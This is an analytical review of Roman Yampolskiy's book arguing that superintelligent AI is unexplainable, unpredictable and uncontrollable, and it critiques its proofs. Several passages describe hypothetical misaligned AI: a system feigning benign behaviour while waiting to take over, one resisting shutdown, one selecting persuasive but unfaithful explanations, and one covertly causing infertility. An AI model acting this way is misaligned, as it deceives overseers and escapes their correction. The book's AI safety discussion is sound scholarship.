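# Roman Yampolskiy's book "AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable" (2024)

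## The book, its question and its thirteen chapters

In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully predict, explain, verify, own or control advanced artificial intelligence, and concludes that nobody can make a superintelligent system safe. CRC Press published the 264-page book in its Chapman & Hall series on artificial intelligence and robotics. Apple's online bookshop gives the release date as 23 February 2024, but Courthouse News, in *Uncontrollable artificial technology could lead to catastrophe, according to new book*, reported that it came out on a Monday earlier that month. The later date looks more likely, since on Tuesday 13 February Jenkins (2024), in *Beyond The Off Button*, still described the book as forthcoming.

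Yampolskiy teaches at the University of Louisville in Kentucky, where he founded a cybersecurity laboratory. His 2008 doctorate was on online poker security. He told UofL News in *UofL AI safety expert says artificial superintelligence could harm humanity* (2024) that his work on catching poker bots led him to think about what would happen as bots became much more capable. The university credits him with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication.

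### The control problem

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in all or nearly all intellectual abilities. The book's argument is mainly about superintelligence.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the preprint behind the book's longest chapter, Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and reduced them to the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". This requires both safety and control, which rules out a machine that protects people by taking every decision away from them, as well as one that obeys a harmful order.

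He then narrows the question to its hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, because a method that worked there would also work on easier cases and he expects that people will eventually have to face the hardest one. He grants that easy cases exist, such as a tic-tac-toe program, which programmers can check in its source code and control completely. He thinks researchers may well achieve "safer AI", but where extinction is possible he considers anything short of 100% safety insufficient, a standard on which much of the book's case depends.

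Yampolskiy starts from the premise that computer scientists normally show that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it. He found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable, yet the whole field of AI safety assumes that it is. This is reasonable advice about where to spend effort, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. The preprint quotes a similar warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy's answer is partly about who carries the burden of proof. He told UofL News that nobody should develop general superintelligence until some company or scientist can prove that a safety mechanism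 scales to any level of intelligence.

### What "impossible" means

Yudkowsky also distinguished two senses of "impossible", and Yampolskiy adopts the distinction. The word can mean that a mathematical proof from specified axioms shows that no method can do a given thing, or simply "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky said that he had always used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy says that he is after the first, which computer scientists call an impossibility result.

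The standard example is the halting problem, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. Given the text of a program and an input for it, will the program eventually stop, or will it run forever? Suppose that someone had written a program H that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use H as a component of another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
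2. D runs H to find out whether P would stop if it received its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

When D receives its own text as input, it loops forever if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. "Behaviour" here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not what its code looks like, and "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "yes". If one could, a programmer could find out whether any program P stops on a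 given input by writing a new program that runs P silently on that input and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

Both theorems rule out a single method that works on all programs. Neither prevents anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from building only programs simple enough to check, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe. How much the theorems matter for AI therefore depends on whether the builders of powerful systems can stay within a class of programs they know how to check.

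### Chapters 2 to 6

After a short introduction, Yampolskiy defends one claim in each of the five central chapters. Most of the book began as separate papers, and the chapters keep the papers' section headings almost unchanged, so the papers are a good guide to them.

Chapter 2, on unpredictability, goes back to Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI*, dated 29 May 2019. Chapter 3 follows *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2019. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, cites later journal versions of both papers. Chapter 4, on verification, grew out of Yampolskiy's 2017 paper on "verifier theory", the study of who or what can check a proof. Chapter 5, on whether anyone can own an advanced AI, is the shortest in the book at about six pages.

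Chapter 6, on control, takes up roughly seventy pages, more than a quarter of the book. Yampolskiy presented parts of the 2020 preprint at two conferences in 2021, and the full journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), came out on 24 May 2022. A passage that Courthouse News quotes from the book follows the preprint nearly sentence for sentence, in a slightly milder tone. The preprint's "Either we prosper or we die" has become "The outcome could be prosperity or extinction".

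### Chapters 7 to 13

The remaining chapters are more loosely connected, and several predate the central argument. Chapter 7 covers the ways an AI can become dangerous. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts these into a grid by time and cause. The examples below are all his.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Someone deliberately trains the system on unsafe data | Designers give it goals at odds with human values | Researchers run an AI found in a signal from space | A self-improving system comes to pursue its own goals |
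| After deployment | A hacker flips a sign, and a system meant to cure cancer maximises cases | The system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps it friendly | The system acts benign for years, waiting to take over |

Yampolskiy regards deliberate malevolent design as the worst case, because a malicious designer can also build in every other fault. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used the book's grid as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

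Chapter 8 covers accidents and is based on Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*. The second author, listed with a Microsoft address, appears to be a joke about the spelling checker. They list sixteen failures, from a 1959 "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real-world problems to a fatal self-driving car crash in 2016, and generalise that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". They also see an exponential trend in the list, but the evidence for it is weak because ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 and 2016, and nobody adjusted the count for the growing number of AI systems in use. Their comparison with cybersecurity is more convincing. A company can usually recover from a break-in, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery, so the safety mechanism would have to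 work every time. The book adds a subsection on preventing failures.

Chapter 9, on personhood, comes from Yampolskiy's *Human Indignity* (2018). He discusses a loophole described by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, in which a person sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever an algorithm determines, and then withdraws, leaving the algorithm in charge of a legal person. The algorithm need not be intelligent, so a few lines of code could gain rights that some people lack. A capable AI could flood the courts with lawsuits or pursue any goal its founder had written into it (Yampolskiy calls such a goal a "selfish meme"). *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for expanding legal personhood. This only partly answers the concern, because the loophole is meant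 to avoid having to persuade a court, but judges would still rule on such a company if somebody challenged it.

In Chapter 10, Yampolskiy claims that simple AI systems are already conscious in a rudimentary way, which may be the book's most contestable claim. In *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, Yampolskiy (2017) proposed a test for qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as what red looks like. The tester shows the system a new visual illusion and asks a multiple-choice question about it. If the system's answers keep matching those of people who see the illusion, the tester should grow more confident that it has experiences. Researchers had already found neural networks susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and he concluded from results like this that the networks were conscious. An obvious objection is that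 a system might predict what people would see without experiencing anything. He replies that a system which simulates a human observer has the observer's experiences, but this assumes that simulation produces experience, which is the point in dispute.

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019), the basis of chapter 11, is unusual in the book because it offers a solution. Yampolskiy divides aligning AI with human values into three steps: learning what each person values, merging those values into one set, and building a system that acts on them. He thinks the merging is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes to skip it by giving every person a separate simulated world that adjusts to that person alone. He admits several weaknesses, including people who want to interfere with everybody else's world and the need for a superintelligence to run the physical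 machinery and share out resources. The need for a superintelligence seems the most serious weakness, because he assumes that it is well aligned, and chapter 6 denies that anyone could guarantee that.

In chapter 12, Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence is not general. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail that test. For example, AI systems can estimate a person's age, sex and smoking habits from a picture of the retina, and he holds that no unaided human could learn to do this. An AGI in his sense would outdo people wherever learning is possible, so he treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, though AGI usually means AI with roughly human-level ability. He then says that the long debate over how fast AI would pass from AGI to superintelligence "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions",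 where hard takeoff means a very rapid jump. But redefining AGI doesn't determine how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take.

The last chapter deals with people who doubt the danger. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, groups their objections under six headings (priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous) and answers most of them in a few sentences. For example, he answers the suggestion that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI by saying that computer viruses are already a crude form of malevolent AI and nobody can simply switch those off. He attributes much of the doubt to conflicts of interest, ignorance of the literature and expertise in the wrong field, and he recommends education as the main remedy. He treats expert opinion inconsistently. He defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific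 consensus, yet when sceptics point out that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that nobody gets to vote on the truth. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, later extended the survey and sorted the objections by the type of mistaken thinking they saw behind each. The 2021 paper also uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who, like Yampolskiy himself, accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe.

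## The limits on predicting, explaining, verifying and owning AI

Chapters 2 to 5 supply most of the premises for the book's later argument about control. Yampolskiy presents most of these claims as impossibility results. He and Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb had graded them about three years before the book came out, in a paper called *Impossibility Results in AI*. The paper lists more than forty theorems and conjectures that bear on AI and marks each as proven, not proven or not rigorous. Some of the grades are lower than a reader of the book would expect.

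### Unpredictability

Unpredictability, as Yampolskiy defines it, is people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. He offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by predicting each one and acting on it.
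3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The idea predates the proof. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, states the general rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play as well as Deep Blue by copying them. The rule doesn't cover tic-tac-toe, because people already know the best moves and a cleverer opponent cannot surprise them.

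The proof's weak point is the step from predicting decisions to being equally smart. A commenter on the Arbital entry pointed out that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and arrive at its exact next move. This would take impractically long, but the prediction would be correct, and making it wouldn't make the person a strong chess player in any ordinary sense. The proof therefore needs to require that the predictor work unaided and finish in time, and to define "smarter" accordingly. Brcic and Yampolskiy graded the result as proven but not rigorous, and queried the definition of "superhuman".

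Even a repaired proof would rule out only exact prediction of every decision. A person who foresaw 999 decisions out of 1,000 would not contradict it. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that it allows for imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions, and they ask how much predictability would be enough. The original paper also grants that people can predict better than chance.

People who know a system's goal can predict things that they could not learn from guessing its moves one at a time. In a chess thought experiment from LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, an observer who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either program's next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange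 move, the observer suspects that it has found something good, whereas the same move from RandomBlue makes the observer expect the game to end sooner.

Yampolskiy quotes two critics who apply this to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about the future from the values the system's creators give it, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought the laws of physics would at least exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy replies that people can know what outcome a system will reach without knowing how it will get there. He argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and he expects most of them to be unsafe.

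Unpredictable moves hardly matter in chess, because every legal route to checkmate is harmless. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The question for safety is whether people could ever put equally reliable limits on what a superintelligence can do in the world. Yampolskiy cites reasons to doubt it, namely that human psychology is complicated and full of surprising weaknesses, and that nobody in the tenth century could have anticipated the methods of the twentieth. This case for unpredictability in practice rests on experience of rich domains. It seems a better argument than the proof, though it shows only that surprises are likely.

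Deep Blue's programmers could trust it to play for a win because they had written its search procedure. The procedures inside a modern neural network form during training rather than being written by programmers, so people who want the same kind of confidence have to find out afterwards what the network is doing.

### Unexplainability and incomprehensibility

Unexplainability is the claim that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the claim that people cannot fully understand a fully accurate explanation of some decisions. Both start from the observation that a decision depends on the whole model and all of its input. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the only perfectly correct explanation is the complete computation, and that any shorter account must omit something.

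*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about an applicant and outputs a yes or a no. A printout of every fact and weight would be accurate but useless, so the lender names only the one or two most important facts. This shorter explanation can mislead. Suppose the lender used a simple sum instead of the network, with each fact adding or subtracting points and any total above zero approved. If income adds 2 points, job history adds 1.5, and the other 98 facts subtract 0.05 each, or 4.9 in all, the total is −1.4 and the lender refuses the loan. An applicant who heard only about income and job history would have expected approval.

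But a short explanation can be entirely true. The lender could tell this applicant that the decision would have been reversed if their debt had been small enough to earn 1.5 more points. That statement is exact, easy to understand and probably what the applicant wants to know. It fails Yampolskiy's test only because he uses "100% accurate" to mean something close to "complete". Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the original paper doesn't specify what an explanation's accuracy is measured against.

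Yampolskiy argues from data compression that some AI decisions have no explanation shorter than the model and its data. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This limit applies to explanations if an explanation is a compressed copy of the model and its data. The counting is correct, but it proves only that some strings can't be compressed, not that any trained network's decisions are among them. Training works by picking up regularities, which are what make data compressible. Yampolskiy also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, though people might well accept that in lending or sentencing.

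Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if we treat decisions as conjectures and explanations as proofs, some decisions will have no explanation. This argument conflates explaining how a program reached a decision with proving that the decision was right. If a program has output a decision, the record of its steps already proves that it did so, and Gödel's theorem never makes a statement of that kind unprovable. The claim that the decision was *right* may be unprovable. Yampolskiy calls an ideal explanation a proof of correctness, as when a chess program justifies giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate in 12 moves. But someone who asks why a system refused a loan usually wants to know what caused the refusal. Brcic and Yampolskiy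 marked unexplainability as not proven because it assumes that explanations are proofs.

They gave incomprehensibility the same mark for much the same reason. They did accept a separate theorem by the mathematician Arthur Charlesworth as proven, but it concerns whether an agent can produce correct proofs about programs, including itself. Yampolskiy argues mostly from the limits of human minds. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, and nobody has scored above an IQ of 250, so people could not understand a concept that needed more than that. Engineers could in principle rewrite any network as a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding. An adult who tells a small child that the stork brings babies faces the same problem as an AI explaining itself to people, because the listener can't understand the true explanation.

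These are good reasons to expect that no single person will completely understand a very capable system, but they are weaker as proof that complete understanding is impossible. Yampolskiy grants that, with unlimited time, people and superintelligent machines might belong to the same theoretical class of computer. People also seldom work on anything complicated alone and unaided. They divide the work, invent notation and write software to help.

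An AI could also choose which explanation to give, which is a more worrying problem for safety. Many simplified explanations fit the same decision, and the listener can't tell which one is faithful without the full computation. Brcic and Yampolskiy call this the "unfairness of explainability" and provide a proof sketch. A lender that refused somebody because of their neighbourhood could cite their income instead, and a system that models its listeners well could pick the explanation they are most likely to accept.

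### How much researchers can recover

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by studying its internals, without relying on the system's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how features influenced one another on a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which helped to produce "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model, switched on California features, and got "Sacramento".

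That experiment is strong evidence that the researchers had found a real step in the computation. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even in those cases it captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring the loss that Yampolskiy describes. One language model turns a snapshot of the target model's internal activity into a paragraph of English, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from the paragraph alone. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the rebuilt snapshots scored 0.6 to 0.8. Each snapshot covers a single layer at a single point in the text, so the scores don't measure how much of the model's reasoning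 researchers understand. The paragraphs also contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentioned.

The paragraphs were still useful, though they fell far below Yampolskiy's standard for an explanation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The paragraphs suggested that the model was treating these users as native speakers of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

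Incomplete explanations are much less help in showing that a system has no faults. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the translation from a network into human terms "inherently lossy" and say that it remains unclear how much is lost. They recommend that researchers who search for a mechanism of deception and find none should report exactly which parts they searched, rather than conclude that none exists. Careful work can also turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 one team explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second team proposed a different explanation in 2024, and in 2025 a third showed that both had missed part of the answer.

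Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) consider this reasoning informative but not always faithful. Even after researchers have traced and verified a mechanism, someone still has to interpret it. *ADAG* (2026) describes a tool that gives much of this work to another language model, whose interpretations also need checking.

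### Unverifiability

Chapter 4 is about unverifiability, the claim that no proof, program or intelligent system can be verified with complete certainty. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), the preprint behind the chapter, Yampolskiy argues mainly from a regress. A proof is only as trustworthy as its checker, which could make a mistake and so needs a checker of its own, and so on. Having a checker verify itself doesn't solve the problem, because a bug could make it approve its own code. In practice the chain usually ends with a person, whose brain nobody knows how to verify.

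Error rates in ordinary mathematics and software partly support this. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of software code.

One objection is that the regress applies to everything, making multiplication tables and bridges as unverifiable as superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself says that his argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". He also says that repeated checking can provide as much assurance as people are willing to commit resources to. If each checker misses one error in a hundred and they fail independently, all three of three checkers will miss only one in a million. The rate would be higher if the checkers shared a flaw, but the regress alone gives no reason to think that it must be too high. Brcic and Yampolskiy marked unverifiability as proven, but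 they treated it as a corollary of Rice's theorem, which does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

A gap between what people prove and what they want is harder to close with more checking. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers about bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". A proof shows that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. If the specification leaves something out, the proof won't reveal it. To show how serious this is for AI, Yampolskiy quotes the formal verification researchers Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who say it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a model must include, let alone model everything the environment could do.

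*Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, makes the most ambitious case for the opposite view. It proposes that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a formal proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Finding such a proof might take a superhuman system, but a simple program could check it, so people would not need to trust the system that found it. This answers most of the regress well, because the part that people have to trust is small enough for many of them to inspect. It also answers a remark Yampolskiy quotes from the verification researcher Gerwin Klein, that nobody can verify a system with truly unexpected behaviour because nobody knows what it will do. A programmer can prove, for example, that a sorting program always puts a list in order without knowing what any particular list will contain.

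This division of labour can work in mathematics. Suppose that a team of AI agents finds a proof, far too long for anyone to read, that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and that a simple program checks every step. Readers can accept the result without following the agents' reasoning if they trust the checking program and read the theorem carefully enough to know what it states. So people can sometimes verify what they can't understand, and Yampolskiy himself wrote in 2016 that mechanical checkers can handle proofs too long or complex for people.

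However, there is no agreed way to state "this system will not harm people" as exactly as a theorem about fluid flow. The objection from Seshia and colleagues therefore applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. Formal proof looks most promising for narrow requirements, such as that a program never sends data outside a given network, and even there the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the engineers described it. For safety in general, writing the specification seems harder than proving that a system meets it.

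### Unownability

Chapter 5 is about whether anyone can own an AI. In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy starts from the view that people can hold a developer responsible for a system's failures only if they can establish who owns it. He argues that a person must show control over something intangible to own it, and that the limits described in earlier chapters make control of an AI hard to show. In his view, nobody has a natural right to own an outcome they could not foresee, and a designer who can't explain how a system works, or can't control it, has a poor claim to be in charge of it.

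Yampolskiy illustrates the danger with a hypothetical example. An AI designs a vaccine that works well in trials and is widely used. To slow the emergence of new variants, the AI has also arranged for the grandchildren of everyone vaccinated to be infertile. The users are satisfied and believe they are in control, and nobody will discover otherwise for decades.

Other obstacles to owning AI are more practical. Thieves can copy a model by sending it many queries and training their own on the answers. Developers can watermark a model by making it answer certain unusual questions in a way that no other model does, but others have found ways to remove watermarks. A developer can also prove ownership by revealing secret details of the training process, but a thief can train the model further to create details that the developer doesn't know. An AI that rewrites itself might soon have little in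 common with the version its owner could describe to a court. If the law ever gave AI systems rights, owning one might count as slavery.

The law has long dealt with property that its owners cannot predict or explain. A person can own a dog without knowing what it will do next. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal must pay for the harm it does even if the keeper took every precaution, partly because the animal is unpredictable. Shareholders own companies that others run, and most have no idea what their company is doing on a given day. If it causes harm, the company itself must pay, while the shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Lawmakers could apply either approach to AI, with very different results for victims, but neither requires an owner who can predict or explain everything.

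Liability doesn't always require ownership. A carmaker may have to pay for a defect in a car it sold years ago. Scherer (2016) asked how legal systems can ensure that victims of autonomous AI receive compensation, and a court can often answer that by looking at who built, sold or used the system. Yampolskiy finds it difficult if not impossible to establish ownership of an AI model "beyond a reasonable doubt", but that is the standard for criminal convictions. Courts usually settle property disputes by a lower standard, the balance of probabilities.

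Yampolskiy's practical obstacles to owning AI are more convincing than the ones he derives from unpredictability and unexplainability. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that property rights have historically depended on traceability, the ability to connect a thing to the person with a claim to it. When people abandon property and nobody can trace its owner, the law can assign it to someone new. AI that copies itself, governs itself and earns its own money makes such rules harder to apply. *Impossibility Results in AI* has no entry for unownability, and Yampolskiy's paper on unownability describes legal ownership of AI only as "hard" in its subtitle. Ownership would be hardest to establish for a system that had copied itself across many computers and changed along the way, because someone it harmed might be unable to find anyone to sue.

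## The argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled

In chapter 6, Yampolskiy argues that people cannot stay safely in control of a superintelligence, whatever kind of control they choose. He tries to prove this for four types of control, then cites as further support theorems from thirteen other fields and his earlier claims that AI is unpredictable, unexplainable and unverifiable.

### Four ways to stop a car

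Yampolskiy illustrates the four types with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for any order, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout |

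He also considers merging people with AI, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck that the combined system would eventually drop.

Yampolskiy sets out to prove that none of the four types of control can provide both safety and control "with 100% certainty". A type that provided both with 99.99% reliability would not contradict this claim.

### The proof

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control by imagining that the AI is given the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, and refusing is also disobedience, so it fails to follow the order either way and is not under complete explicit control. He took the idea from the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and from Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

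The argument works against an AI that must obey every possible order, but designers don't have to build one. A car that accepts only "stop", "go" and the name of a destination can't be given a contradictory order. A more flexible system could reply that such an order makes no sense, which harms nobody. Yampolskiy says that "Disobey!" is different from an order nobody could fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but he doesn't explain why the difference matters for safety.

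In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy concede most of this. They class uncontrollability as proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions", meaning special cases such as self-contradictory orders. They say the proof covers only explicit control and leaves the other three types open. They also point out that the same proof would show that people cannot control each other, or even themselves. Generals can command armies even though no soldier can obey the order "Disobey!"

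A better reason to reject explicit control is that people give bad orders, and a superintelligence that took them literally would carry them out. Yampolskiy argues that if malicious people can't control the AI, then everybody else has lost control of it too, and if they can, it is dangerous. This is a real difficulty, but humanity can control something without letting any one person do whatever they like with it. Banks let customers withdraw money while keeping most thieves out, and the US Air Force requires more than one officer to launch a nuclear missile. Neither arrangement is perfect, and the stakes would be higher with a superintelligence.

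Delegated control gives up control by definition, so the remaining question is whether it would be safe. Yampolskiy's target is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should carry out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Yampolskiy calls present humanity H₀ and the humanity at the end of this extrapolation H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀. He then argues as follows:

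1. H₀ would not accept a sudden switch to the values of H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀.
2. The AI would serve H₁₀₀₀₀₀₀₀, so it would be in conflict with the people alive now.
3. It would therefore have to force the new values on them or replace them with people who already held those values.

He thinks the extrapolated humanity would probably come to value something dangerous, such as antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. He gives no evidence for this, though he quotes a scenario by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger that shows how it could happen. In it, a benevolent superintelligence reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing, and concludes that non-existence would be best for everyone.

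In his full proposal, which Yampolskiy quotes earlier in the preprint, Yudkowsky also says that the AI should follow people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If people alive now would reject a leap to alien values, an AI that imposed those values would violate the proposal. This doesn't show that anyone could build an AI that followed the proposal. Yampolskiy also argues that an adviser with the same values as people would not be very useful, so a superintelligent one would need different values. This confuses values with knowledge. A doctor can want exactly what her patient wants, the patient's recovery, and still be useful because she knows more medicine.

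His argument about the loss of control is stronger. He compares humans under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, who are far safer with their parents than without them but are not in charge. Yudkowsky himself expected a time when "the last decision is made" and the programmers have no further special role.

Yampolskiy covers the remaining two types, implicit and aligned control, in little more than a sentence. He calls them intermediates between the two extremes, each trading safety against control "without guaranteeing either". When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the 2022 journal version on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that Yampolskiy had dealt poorly with two extremes and had not supported the claim that nothing in between could work.

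The objection seems right. A shower can be too hot at one end of the dial and too cold at the other and still be comfortable in between. Yampolskiy's own example also counts against him, because a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder gives the passenger the stop they asked for and is safer than one that brakes in traffic. Automatic emergency braking makes a car both more autonomous and safer, although he calls increased autonomy "synonymous with decreased safety". He also accepts that people could trade some capability for some control and find an equilibrium at which a system would be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". So his case against the middle types depends on treating any remaining risk as unacceptable.

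### Theorems from other fields

Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on von Wendt and Ellen's summary, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and gave too little credit to its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Yampolskiy reasons that if controlling a superintelligence requires solving a provably unsolvable problem, then control is impossible too. The logic is sound, but for each theorem he needs to show that control requires what the theorem rules out.

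One of Yampolskiy's main examples is the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired state, and the theorem is roughly that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But the theorem concerns optimal regulators, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house within a degree or so of a comfortable temperature without any model of the weather or the insulation. A superintelligence, unlike a house, might look for ways around its controls, which is a good reason to expect crude ones to fail, but that reason is independent of the theorem.

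Ashby's law of requisite variety states that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. If a machine can go wrong in ten ways and each needs its own remedy, a controller with nine remedies will sometimes fail. Yampolskiy infers that anything able to keep a superintelligence safe would itself need general intelligence, and would be just as hard to control. However, cutting the power is one remedy that works against many faults. His better argument against that remedy is that a capable system might resist being switched off because it realises it couldn't then achieve its goal.

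Several of the other theorems show that certain goals can't all be met at once. Suppose a lender's test approves 80% of the applicants who would repay a loan and 20% of those who wouldn't. In a group of 100 people of whom 50 would repay, it approves 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones, so 80% of its approvals are correct. In a group of 100 of whom only 20 would repay, it approves 16 good borrowers and 16 bad ones, so only half are correct. The test has the same error rates for both groups, but its approvals are less reliable in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that no test can avoid this kind of conflict unless it is perfect or the groups have the same repayment rate. This limit matters for lending, but it also applies to human loan officers, who aren't considered uncontrollable.

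### Rice's theorem and the 9% estimate

Rice's theorem is more directly relevant because it is about checking what programs do. Yampolskiy argues that safety is a non-trivial property, so nobody can write a program that tests every candidate AI for it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem in the same way and concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. The theorem supports that conclusion only for a verifier that must work on every program.

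Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell reply that people don't have to test arbitrary programs, since they can design a particular program to be safe. Russell agrees that controlling a finished machine of unknown design would be hopeless: "If that were the task, we would be toast." He compares such a machine to one that arrived from outer space.

Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks that in practice the first AGI will probably be close to an arbitrary program. He estimates the odds from attendance at a leading machine learning conference:

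1. About 10,000 researchers attend, of whom up to 100 go to the safety workshop.
2. To be generous, he counts each safety researcher as ten times as productive as the others, so the 100 count as 1,000.
3. The other 9,900 count once each, which makes a total of 10,900.
4. The chance that the first AGI comes from people who designed it for safety is therefore 1,000 / 10,900, or about 9%.

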